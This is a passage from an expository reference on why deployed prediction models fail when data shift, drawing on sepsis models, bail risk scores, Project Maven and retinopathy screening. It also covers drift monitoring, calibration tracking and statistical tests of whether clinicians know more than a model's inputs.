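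Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, including Michigan's. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, clearly better than the original version's 0.65 to 0.84 in the same health systems. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's range was still 0.80 to 0.90, so most of its accuracy does not depend on those orders. It still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct.

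Two other evaluations are less favorable. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system without showing its scores to staff. The model's AUROC was 0.89. Excluding scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but excluding those from after the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75. The model may therefore still rely partly on signs that staff already suspect sepsis. In the same comparison, a second measure of accuracy, which puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Excluding the later scores could have changed the mix of patients as well as the information about them, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

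In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the second version in two ways on the same 31,951 stays. The usual method takes one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86. The other method checks hour by hour whether a high score is followed by sepsis within eight hours. It gave 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figure is closer to what nurses experience, because they have to respond to alerts without knowing how the stay will end. These hospitals used the model without training it on their own patients, which probably lowered both figures.

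More than 100 health care organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 used the second, according to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues report.

None of these tests can entirely remove the staff's influence, because they all treat the first order as the moment when someone became suspicious. A nurse may have been worried for an hour before that. Dutta and colleagues list nurses' charted assessments among the second version's inputs, so her worry could affect the model's output through her charting before anyone places an order.

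### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Staff decisions can also affect which outcomes the records contain. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. To train a risk score for this decision, a developer needs to know what past defendants did while they were free. If a judge detained someone, that information doesn't exist. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for defendants whom judges released.

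In an invented example, 1,000 defendants have identical recorded inputs, such as charge, age and number of earlier arrests. The judge releases 700 of them, and the police rearrest 70 before trial. A model trained on these records will estimate a 10% risk of rearrest for all such defendants. That estimate is right for the whole group only if 10% of the 300 in jail would also have been rearrested had they been released.

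| | Defendants | Rearrests in the records | Rearrests if all were free and the judge had spotted the riskier ones | Rearrests if all were free and the judge had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Detained | 300 | Unknown | 120 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | Unknown | 190 (19%) | 100 (10%) |

The same records could arise in two ways. The judge may have noticed something that wasn't in the file. Perhaps some defendants had family in the courtroom who offered them a place to stay, and the judge detained those who had nobody. If 40% of the detained defendants would have been rearrested, the true risk for the whole group is 19%. Alternatively, the judge's choices may have had nothing to do with risk, in which case the model's 10% is correct.

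The general form is another weighted average:

$$P(Y \mid X) = 0.7\,P(Y \mid X, \text{released}) + 0.3\,P(Y \mid X, \text{detained})$$

The data supply everything on the right except the last probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the risk for the group could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. Collecting more cases from the same court would not narrow this range. Testing the model wouldn't help either, because the developer can test it only on released defendants, and for them 10% is correct.

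If the court relied on the score and released all 1,000, rearrests would rise to 19% under the first possibility. The model's error in this example is larger when the judge is good at the job. A judge who reads unrecorded cues well releases defendants who are safer than their files suggest, and the model attributes their safety to the files. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that judges predict reoffending well, but the records would not show whether they do.

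Something similar happens on the nurse's ward when treatment works. Suppose she calls a doctor for the 50 grey patients, and the doctor prevents half of the 20 deteriorations that would otherwise have occurred. The records then show 10 deteriorations among the grey patients and 19 among the others, so the model learns a risk of 2.9% for patients with normal vital signs instead of 3.9%. It will underestimate the danger wherever no nurse is there to call a doctor. The records here include an outcome for every patient, but each outcome depends on the care that patient received.

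Sepsis records have a less obvious version of this problem. Under Sepsis-3, the definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis therefore leaves out any sepsis that staff never treated. Patients with untreated sepsis are recorded as not having it, so if the model raises an alert for one of them, the evaluation counts a false alarm, even though an alert could do the most good in such a case.

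The definition can also err in the other direction. Staff in the four health systems could see the alerts, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as septic. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates changed little after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

Researchers can make the selection worse by cleaning their data. They often drop patients with too few entries, because a model can't learn much from an almost empty record. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services in New York. Those in a high-risk class had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest class. A rule that keeps only well-documented patients will therefore keep a disproportionate number of sick ones. This creates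 an input shift, because healthy people will make up a much larger share of the patients the model is used on than of those it was trained on.

### Targets that stand in for something else

The program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined predicted the cost of care because hospitals and insurers record bills, but not how much care each person needs. In a hypothetical example, two patients each need ten clinic visits a year, at $200 a visit. One attends all ten, and the other, who lives two bus rides away, attends six, so the records show costs of $2,000 and $1,200. A model that predicts $1,200 for patients like the second one is accurate about cost, but it ranks them below someone who needs seven visits and attends all of them, at $1,400. A nurse who asked the second patient about missed appointments would learn that the patient needs more care than the bills show.

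Payment can also change what doctors record about people whose health stays the same. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression led to a large increase in new depression-related diagnoses. They also note that the date on a diabetes code is the day the doctor made the diagnosis, which may be long after the disease began. A model that predicts the code is therefore predicting a visit to the doctor as well as the disease.

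The same issue explains part of the dispute over the first Epic model. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. Hospitals write billing codes to get paid for care they have given. The codes are a convenient label for sepsis but a weak guide to when it began, and an early-warning model depends on that timing.

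Clinical definitions don't fully solve this. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three standard definitions of sepsis. Under a definition common in research, sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits and the model's AUROC was 0.89. Under the definition used for hospital quality reporting, the figures were 1.2% and 0.94, and under the one used for public-health surveillance, they were 2.0% and 0.85. Hospitals had trained the model to predict the research definition, yet its AUROC was highest on the quality-reporting one.

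There is some evidence that the research definition of sepsis also comes too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, based on descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicted Sepsis-3 onset four hours ahead would look impressive in a validation study but would still be three hours later than those clinicians wanted to act. Because all eight patients had sepsis, the survey can't show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated. Reading a case description is also easier than spotting the patient on a busy ward. But the survey does suggest that an operator who acts before the model raises an alert may be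 responding to illness that doesn't yet meet the definition the model was trained to predict.

### Other places, seasons and equipment

The records discussed so far came from the same kind of setting as the one where staff use the model. Armies rarely have such records. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017, used machine learning to find objects in drone video. That December, the team sent its first product to the Middle East to pick out people, vehicles and types of building in footage from ScanEagle drones. It identified about 60% of objects correctly in the first few days. After just over a week and several software updates, the figure was about 80%, according to the news site Defense One, as cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

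In 2024, the journalist Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Most later discussions of Maven cite the 60% figure. The system's training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. The software has changed since, so these figures are out of date. They also give little information about the kinds of mistakes the system made, and missing a truck has different consequences from mistaking a bus for a tank.

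According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

These failures differ from the nurse's case because the model received everything an analyst would see in the video. People were as visible in the Philippines as they had been in Afghanistan, but an analyst is better at recognising them against an unfamiliar background. In the terms of this reference, the move was a severe input shift. The remedy is new cases, as with the employment model that Cai and colleagues trained without anyone over 25. New cases can take a lot of work to produce, since training a single algorithm could take 10,000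 accurately labelled images, according to the review. The damaged tanks are less clear-cut, because an analyst may recognise a tank without its turret and also conclude that it is no longer worth attacking. That conclusion depends on the purpose of the search as well as on the image.

It is hard to know how well the current system, Maven Smart System, copes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it as an output of the original project, and The Wire China reports that it is now part of all the US military's commands. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the army developed the system, does not describe it in detail because it is still in operational use, so outsiders can only quote percentages from earlier software.

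Hospitals differ more than one might expect, even when they use the same records software. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a patient's other problems when the patient is already very sick. The nurse's new ward also has sicker patients, though the study doesn't show that a missing cue caused the model's worse performance.

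The second version has a similar problem. In the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one and 37 in another, although each system had trained the model on its own patients. A doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what a score of 30 means. The model is also unreliable during a patient's first hour in hospital unless a blood count is available. Between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour before they had a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand. Whom the model can help therefore depends partly on how quickly a hospital can draw and analyse blood, whereas a nurse can see that a patient looks grey on arrival.

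When Google tried out a system in Thai clinics for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, the main difficulty was with equipment and rooms. The system had matched specialists when grading stored photographs of the retina. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The nurses took the photographs between other duties, often in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and some pictures were too dark or blurry for the system. It rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%.

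Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, and the Maven models might have done less badly in the jungle with a similar rule. But in Thailand, patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong in the picture, and some would have had to take time off work. Beede and colleagues studied how the clinics worked with the system, not how accurate its grades were, so the 21% is the share of cases it couldn't handle and doesn't measure how well it did on the rest.

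## Can monitoring the data reveal the gap?

The system in the Thai clinics checked each photograph separately and rejected the ones it couldn't grade. A hospital can also check whole groups of patients by comparing a model's recent inputs, outputs or accuracy with earlier ones. Tests on inputs and outputs would raise no alarm on the nurse's new ward, but counting outcomes could reveal the problem in little more than a week. None of these checks would find anything wrong on the original ward.

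### Tests on the inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same population. In monitoring, it compares recent cases with the training data or with cases from an earlier period. For a single measurement such as pulse, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each possible pulse, it compares the share of patients in each set at or below that value, then takes the largest difference. The monitor raises an alarm if chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

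An X-ray contains too many measurements to test one by one, so Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, had a neural network compress each chest X-ray into 512 numbers. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy between two sets of X-rays, which measures how much less alike images from different sets are than images from the same set. They shuffled the images between the sets many times, recalculating the discrepancy each time, and counted a shift if the real sets differed more than about 95% of the shuffled ones did.

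Input tests don't require outcomes, so a hospital can run them as soon as enough new cases arrive. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Every night, the program compares the past month's inputs and predictions with the development data. It also tracks how many values are missing or out of range.

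Such tests can catch changes that make software less accurate. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* evaluated software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected sudden switches to another manufacturer's X-ray machines and to patients of a different age, and the software was less accurate after each switch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) simulated a hospital that takes 100 images a day, and its method could detect a change from adults' chest X-rays to children's. These are large changes, though, and a radiologist would probably notice them too.

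An input shift can also be harmless. In a simulation by Dockès and colleagues, the new patients were older than those in the training data, but a flexible model still separated sick people from healthy ones well. An alarm there would have led to a needless investigation. The opposite error, a missed danger, matters more to the nurse. Her new patients have the same vital signs as the old ones, so an input test will raise alarms only by chance, however many patients it includes. If grey patients had slightly faster pulses, a large enough sample might reveal the change in pulse, but not the greater danger.

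### Tests on the outputs

Black-box shift detection applies a two-sample test to the model's outputs, so it requires neither outcomes nor access to the model's inner workings. The model that Kore and colleagues used gave each X-ray 14 probabilities, one per finding, and the test compared these probabilities between two periods. It was nearly as sensitive as a test that combined the outputs with the compressed images, probably in part because it is unaffected by image changes that don't alter the predictions.

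A fixed model calculates its outputs from its inputs, so a test of the outputs can't detect a change that leaves the inputs unchanged. On the nurse's new ward, the model still outputs 3.9% for every patient with normal vital signs.

Kore and colleagues tried these tests on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The combined test detected the first wave of COVID-19 and its end, though with a delay. The model's AUROC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect shifts, which is true, but the flat AUROC could also mean that the shift did little harm. It is hard to tell which, because the model's 14 findings didn't include COVID-19, so its AUROC could not show whether it was missing the new disease. The correct answers also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Kore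 and colleagues warn that a shift can affect these labels too.

Kore and colleagues also created artificial shifts by replacing part of a sample with one kind of patient. The combined test detected the shift when they replaced 5% of the sample with people aged 18 to 35, but with people over 65 they had to replace 30%. They could not explain the difference, so a hospital can't assume its monitor protects all patients equally.

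The test's sensitivity depended heavily on the number of images. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected an increase in male patients once the extra men made up 40% of the new set. With 500, it never detected the increase. A large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one would need months, so monitoring can be slow even when it doesn't have to wait for outcomes.

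### Counting outcomes

Calibration tracking compares the model's predicted risks with what happened to the patients. It requires outcome data, but it can detect a change in outcomes even when the inputs haven't changed. On the nurse's new ward, someone would measure what percentage of patients with normal vital signs deteriorate and compare it with the predicted 3.9%.

The number of patients this takes depends on how often the hospital will tolerate a false alarm and how often it will tolerate missing a real change. A common choice is a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. If the true rate is still 3.9%, the test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time, and if the rate has risen to 11.5%, it detects the rise about 80% of the time. The usual approximation, which treats the observed rate as normally distributed, gives

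$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.039 \times 0.961} + 0.84\sqrt{0.115 \times 0.885}}{0.115 - 0.039}\right)^2 \approx 73$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each square root measures how much one patient's outcome varies at the old or new rate, and the denominator is the size of the rise. Among 73 patients, about three would deteriorate at the old rate and about eight at the new one, and the alarm goes off at seven. With so few events, the approximation slightly overstates the power, and an exact calculation gives a 75% chance of seven or more deteriorations at the new rate, rather than 80%.

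If ten such patients arrive each day and each outcome is known within a day, collecting 73 outcomes takes just over a week. That is far fewer than the thousands of X-rays that Kore and colleagues needed, because the test concerns one rate in one group, and that rate has nearly tripled.

Monitoring can reveal the gap only if it tracks the right measure. The AUROC among patients with normal vital signs is 0.5 on both wards, so a hospital that tracked only this figure would see no change. Mixing these patients with others could also dilute the rise. Kore and colleagues similarly found that accuracy for individual diseases was more sensitive to shifts than average accuracy across all 14 findings, but also noisier.

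Real outcomes usually take longer to learn than this calculation assumes. Delay doesn't change the number of results needed, 73, but it increases the number of patients the model scores before anyone can know it is wrong. If the outcome took 30 days to establish, the ward would have scored about 370 such patients by the time the 73rd result came in. The Allegheny County hotline score covers the two years after a call, so full results for today's calls won't be available for two years.

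Outcomes missing at random have a similar effect. If half are unavailable, the hospital must follow 146 patients to learn 73 outcomes. Losing particular kinds of patients does more harm. Suppose patients who get worse often move to another hospital, and half of the deteriorations never reach the ward's records. The recorded rate then falls to 6.1%, and the calculation requires about 700 known outcomes.

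Treatment can hide the rise altogether. The table assumes nobody intervened on the ward that supplied the training data, while on the new ward the nurse calls a doctor for every grey patient.

| Deteriorations prevented among 100 grey patients who would otherwise deteriorate | Rate in the records | Known outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5% | 73 |
| 50 | 6.5% | About 510 |
| 76 | 3.9% | No number is enough |

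In the last row, 24 grey patients and 15 others deteriorate out of 1,000, exactly as the model predicts. The model seems perfectly calibrated because the nurse and the doctor are making up for its error. If a hospital cut back on nurses' rounds because of this result, more patients would soon deteriorate. Yan and colleagues describe the same difficulty when staff act on a model's own warnings. If a warning leads to treatment that works, the patient stays well and the warning is recorded as a mistake. They call this an open research question.

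Frequent checking also increases the number of outcomes needed. If a hospital runs a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm every night, its chance of at least one false alarm over a year is far higher than 5%. Lowering the chance to 1% per test raises the number needed from 73 to 102, and the risk would still build up over repeated tests.

Tracking outcomes on the original ward does not reveal the gap, because the model's average is correct there. Detecting what the nurse could add requires some record of what she thought, such as her overrides.

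### Finding out why performance fell

An alarm on the new ward shows that the model's prediction is too low, but not why. Cai and colleagues, whose employment models appeared earlier, developed a method for dividing a fall in performance between input shift and outcome shift. Loss here means any measure of prediction error. Let P be the training data, Q the new data, and $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ the model's average loss on cases with inputs x in each. The method also uses a third population, S, made up of the kinds of cases that are common in both. The increase in loss is then

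$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_P]}_{\text{outcome shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}$$

The terms for hard familiar cases and for unfamiliar cases both measure input shift. The outcome-shift term compares the model's loss on the same kinds of cases in the old and new data, so a change in the mix of cases can't affect it.

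Nobody can sample from S directly, so Cai and colleagues approximate it:

1. They calculate the model's average loss in the training data and in the new data.
2. They train a second model to guess, from the inputs alone, which of the two data sets a case came from.
3. They give more weight to cases that resemble the other data set, so that both sets come to represent the shared population.
4. They recalculate the losses with these weights and take the differences.

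Each part suggests a different repair. Reweighting old data may help with hard familiar cases, and new data are needed for unfamiliar ones. If the outcome-shift term is large, it may help to look for a missing input or collect outcomes in the new setting. Cai and colleagues moved a model from West Virginia to Maryland without giving it data on education, and the method attributed much of the drop in performance to outcome shift. When they trained a model on data with too many young people, the method attributed most of the drop to input shift. They could check these results because they had created the shifts themselves, but a hospital usually can't do this.

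The method needs outcomes from the new setting, though fewer than training a new model would take. It also can't measure outcome shift for inputs that occur in only one of the two data sets. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers tests for whether a distribution changed, rather than how much the change hurt the model. It has separate tests for changes in inputs, in outcomes, and in each given the other.

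On the nurse's ward, the inputs are identical, so the entire loss in performance is due to outcome shift. One way to measure this loss is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for a patient who deteriorates and 0 for one who doesn't. For patients with normal vital signs, the score rises from 0.037 on the original ward to 0.108 on the new one. Predicting an 11.5% risk for all of them would reduce it only to 0.102, while knowing who is grey would reduce it to 0.075. That is still about twice the original score, because the new ward has more patients whose outcomes are uncertain. A large outcome-shift term therefore doesn't mean that correcting the model will recover all the lost performance.

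Cai and colleagues also examined a model that classifies land use from satellite images. Its developers had trained it to represent old and new images in ways that were hard to tell apart, hoping it would work equally well on both. The loss from input shift fell, but the loss from outcome shift grew, and the model was no more accurate on new images than an ordinary one. Matching the representations does not ensure accuracy if the same representation now goes with a different answer.

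### Which kind of shift is more common?

If most real shifts were input shifts, the blind spot in input tests would matter less. To investigate this, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a collection of data sets called WhyShift, described in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They trained models on American census records and traffic data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. Their main analysis covered 169 such pairs. Where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, they used the method of Cai and colleagues to divide the loss between input shift and outcome shift. Outcome shift accounted for most of the loss in either 80% or 87% of pairs (the paper gives both figures).

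A model trained on taxi trips in New York lost 16 points when used in Bogotá, all because of outcome shift. An income model trained on data from California lost 10 points when used in Puerto Rico, and outcome shift caused 89% of that loss. The largest differences between California and Puerto Rico were among college-educated people in business and education jobs, so an analyst could start by asking what the census leaves out about those jobs.

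*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a larger version of the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), last revised in 2025, covers eight data sets and 172 pairs and still finds that outcome shifts are the most common kind. This supports the suspicion that tests on inputs miss much of what goes wrong with tabular data. But census and traffic records may not be typical of data from hospitals or courts, and the researchers only conjecture that missing inputs cause the outcome shifts. They also found that models transferred fairly well between demographic groups in several popular data sets, including one on reoffending.

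Input shift was prominent in only one of the natural cases, a model of public health insurance coverage trained on data from 2010 and tested on data from 2017. The model lost 6 points, and outcome shift accounted for 13% of the loss. This was also the case that compared two periods instead of two places. Hospitals mostly monitor a model over time in one place, so input tests may be more useful to them than the overall figures suggest. One example is weak evidence, but it would fit the nurse's case, where the trouble starts when the hospital moves the model to another ward.

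### Silent trials

A hospital can do some of this checking before anyone relies on a model. In a silent trial, the model scores real patients as they come in, but the staff treating them don't see the scores. The evaluation of the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham worked this way. In the Toronto program, every model goes through a silent trial, and the clinical team then decides whether the model is accurate and useful enough. Yan and colleagues say that the length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts it.

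Running a model on live data can expose errors that tests on old records miss. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 9:00 and enters it at 9:40. In a test on old records, a developer who uses the measurement time could give the model that reading for a prediction at 9:10. In a silent trial, which runs on live data, the model wouldn't have the reading until 9:40.

A silent trial on the nurse's new ward could reveal the rise from 3.9% to 11.5% before the model misled anyone. Staff can't see the scores, so the scores can't change treatment in ways that hide the model's mistakes. But the nurse still calls a doctor for grey patients, and her calls can lower the recorded rate, as they do in the table.

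The trial also can't show how staff will respond once they see the scores, so monitoring has to continue after it ends. Kelly and colleagues point out that introducing a model can change clinical practice and therefore the data the model receives. For example, if nurses start checking low-scoring patients less often, the records will contain fewer vital signs for those patients than they did during the trial.

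### What the FDA has asked for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has asked for advice on monitoring twice since 2025. In September 2025, its *Request For Public Comment* sought practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use. It covered methods for managing "performance drift", including how to detect changes in inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It also included questions about what should trigger monitoring and how to respond (In Compliance Magazine, *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The FDA described the document as material for discussion, not draft or final guidance.

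In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which describes several possible approaches to monitoring them in proportion to risk. Many of these devices run on another company's general-purpose model, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may need to monitor that model as well as their own. The FDA paper also lists silent trials, called "shadow deployment", among the ways to confirm that a device works in practice, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA paper drew more than 500 comments. Like the 2025 request, the paper imposes no requirements.

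The most consequential idea in the paper may be accepting more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The FDA is considering this trade, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Evidence from before approval is already thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025, and found only three evaluated on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Companies may have done other studies without registering or publishing them. Monitoring can make up for missing evidence only if it includes outcomes, because a device could pass every test on its inputs and outputs while underestimating the risk to patients like the nurse's by two-thirds.

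## When operators disagree with the model, how can one tell whether they know something?

Suppose a nurse calls a doctor for a patient whose predicted risk is 3.9%. She may have seen that the patient was grey, or she may have been thinking of last week's emergency. She might also have let the same patient sleep on another day. The records show the same override, which is an operator's decision against the model's recommendation, in each case. Among patients for whom the model has identical data, checking whether those she worries about do worse than the rest is more informative than counting how often she is right, because most of the patients she calls for will be fine even if noticing their colour is useful.

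### Swapping judgments within pairs

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test. It starts from the assumption that the operator knows nothing relevant beyond the recorded inputs. If Ŷ is the operator's judgment, this means that

$$H_0: Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

In words, someone who already has a patient's recorded inputs would learn nothing more about the outcome from the operator's judgment. The test looks for evidence against this assumption in four steps:

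1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the operator's errors in the real data.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two judgments, so that each case gets the judgment the operator made about the other. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times and calculate the share of swapped data sets that have fewer errors than the real one. Where the counts are equal, toss a coin to decide whether to include that data set.

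This share is very nearly the p-value, the probability of doing this well by luck. If the operator has only the recorded inputs to go on, her two judgments in a pair could as easily have been the other way round, so swapping them should make no systematic difference to the number of errors. If she has seen something else, swapping will usually add errors.

In this example, the nurse on the new ward has the imperfect eyesight described earlier, so she spots 70% of the grey patients and wrongly sees greyness in 10% of the others. She assesses 140 patients with normal vital signs, who form 70 pairs. For now, we assume that her calls don't affect what happens to them.

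Most of the pairs can't affect the result. Exchanging her judgments within a pair leaves the number of errors the same if she called for both patients or neither, or if both patients had the same outcome. The test therefore depends on the pairs in which she called for only one patient and only one patient deteriorated. At her error rates there would be about eight such pairs, and in seven of them she would have called for the one who deteriorated.

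In a swapped data set, each of the eight pairs is equally likely to be right or wrong, so there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely results. One has all eight pairs right, which beats the nurse. Eight have exactly seven right, which ties with her. Counting half of the ties gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8}{256} = \frac{5}{256} \approx 0.02$$

Luck alone would produce a result this good about 2% of the time.

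The test also works on the original ward, where monitoring would find nothing wrong, but it takes longer because fewer patients deteriorate. The nurse would have to assess about 500 patients to produce eight informative pairs.

An operator can pass the test without being more accurate than the model. Alur and colleagues describe an imaginary expert who notices only whether each cue is above or below average and whose judgments also contain random error. A model with precise data on the recorded cues can easily be more accurate than this expert, even though the expert has information that the model lacks.

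### Emergency physicians and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The physician has to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine inputs, such as pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Alur and colleagues treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of going home.

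The physicians' accuracy was unimpressive, with 55% of their decisions correct. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome. Admitting everyone with a score of 2 or more would have been correct for 60% of patients and caught 98% of the adverse outcomes, compared with the physicians' 99%.

The test gave a different picture. Its results for increasing numbers of pairs were:

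| Pairs of patients | Pairs where a swap adds errors | Pairs where a swap removes errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

In the run with 1,000 pairs, the two patients in each pair had identical values for all nine inputs. Only 44 pairs were informative, and the physicians got 42 of those right. This is strong evidence that their decisions reflected information missing from the nine inputs. One plausible source is the patient's use of blood-thinning medicine, which makes severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include it, but a physician can ask about it.

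The test shows that a particular list of inputs is missing something, but not whether anyone could record it. In that example, some hospitals will have the patient's medicines on file, so a model with more inputs might already have part of what the physicians knew.

Another difficulty is that the study defined adverse outcomes differently for patients in hospital and at home. Urgent treatment can count as an adverse outcome for a patient in hospital, but only death or readmission counts for a patient at home. If someone bled at home and recovered there, the physician who sent them home would appear to have been right. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is much reduced because a specialist usually decides on urgent treatment and the data include readmissions. Some of it probably remains.

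The patients also came from three hospitals, and the main analysis matched them only on the nine inputs. One hospital might admit people more readily and also have sicker patients. In a pair drawn from two hospitals, the admitted patient would then tend to be the sicker one, even if no physician noticed anything about either. Pairing patients only within the same hospital would rule this out.

Exact matches were possible because the score uses a few coarse inputs. With hundreds of measurements, no two patients are alike, so the test must pair similar patients instead. The physician may then be responding to a small recorded difference, which would look like outside knowledge in the test results. Using more pairs provides more data but makes the matches worse, and 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row were not identical. A result that isn't significant also proves little, since there may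 have been too few informative pairs.

### Which patients is the operator's opinion useful for?

A hospital wants to know which patients need a physician's opinion, but the test gives only one result for all of them together. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) first tried sorting 2,893 of the bleeding patients by identical inputs, which produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Testing each group at the usual 5% level would produce about 33 false positives even if the physicians knew nothing beyond those inputs, and a threshold strict enough to prevent this is very hard for a tiny group to pass.

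Grouping patients by their score gave larger groups. The physicians' decisions predicted outcomes at most scores, including those just above and below 2. But this shows only that their decisions added information to the score. The physicians may have made better use of the same inputs.

The 2024 study therefore groups patients whom no model of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every model f of that type,

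$$|\text{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \leq \alpha$$

where α is a small number. In other words, within the group, no such model's predictions go up and down with the outcomes to any useful degree. All patients with normal vital signs form a group of this kind for the nurse's model. For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues chose small decision trees, which ask at most three yes-or-no questions about each patient. This reduced more than 5,000 patient profiles to seven groups, and the physicians' judgments still added information.

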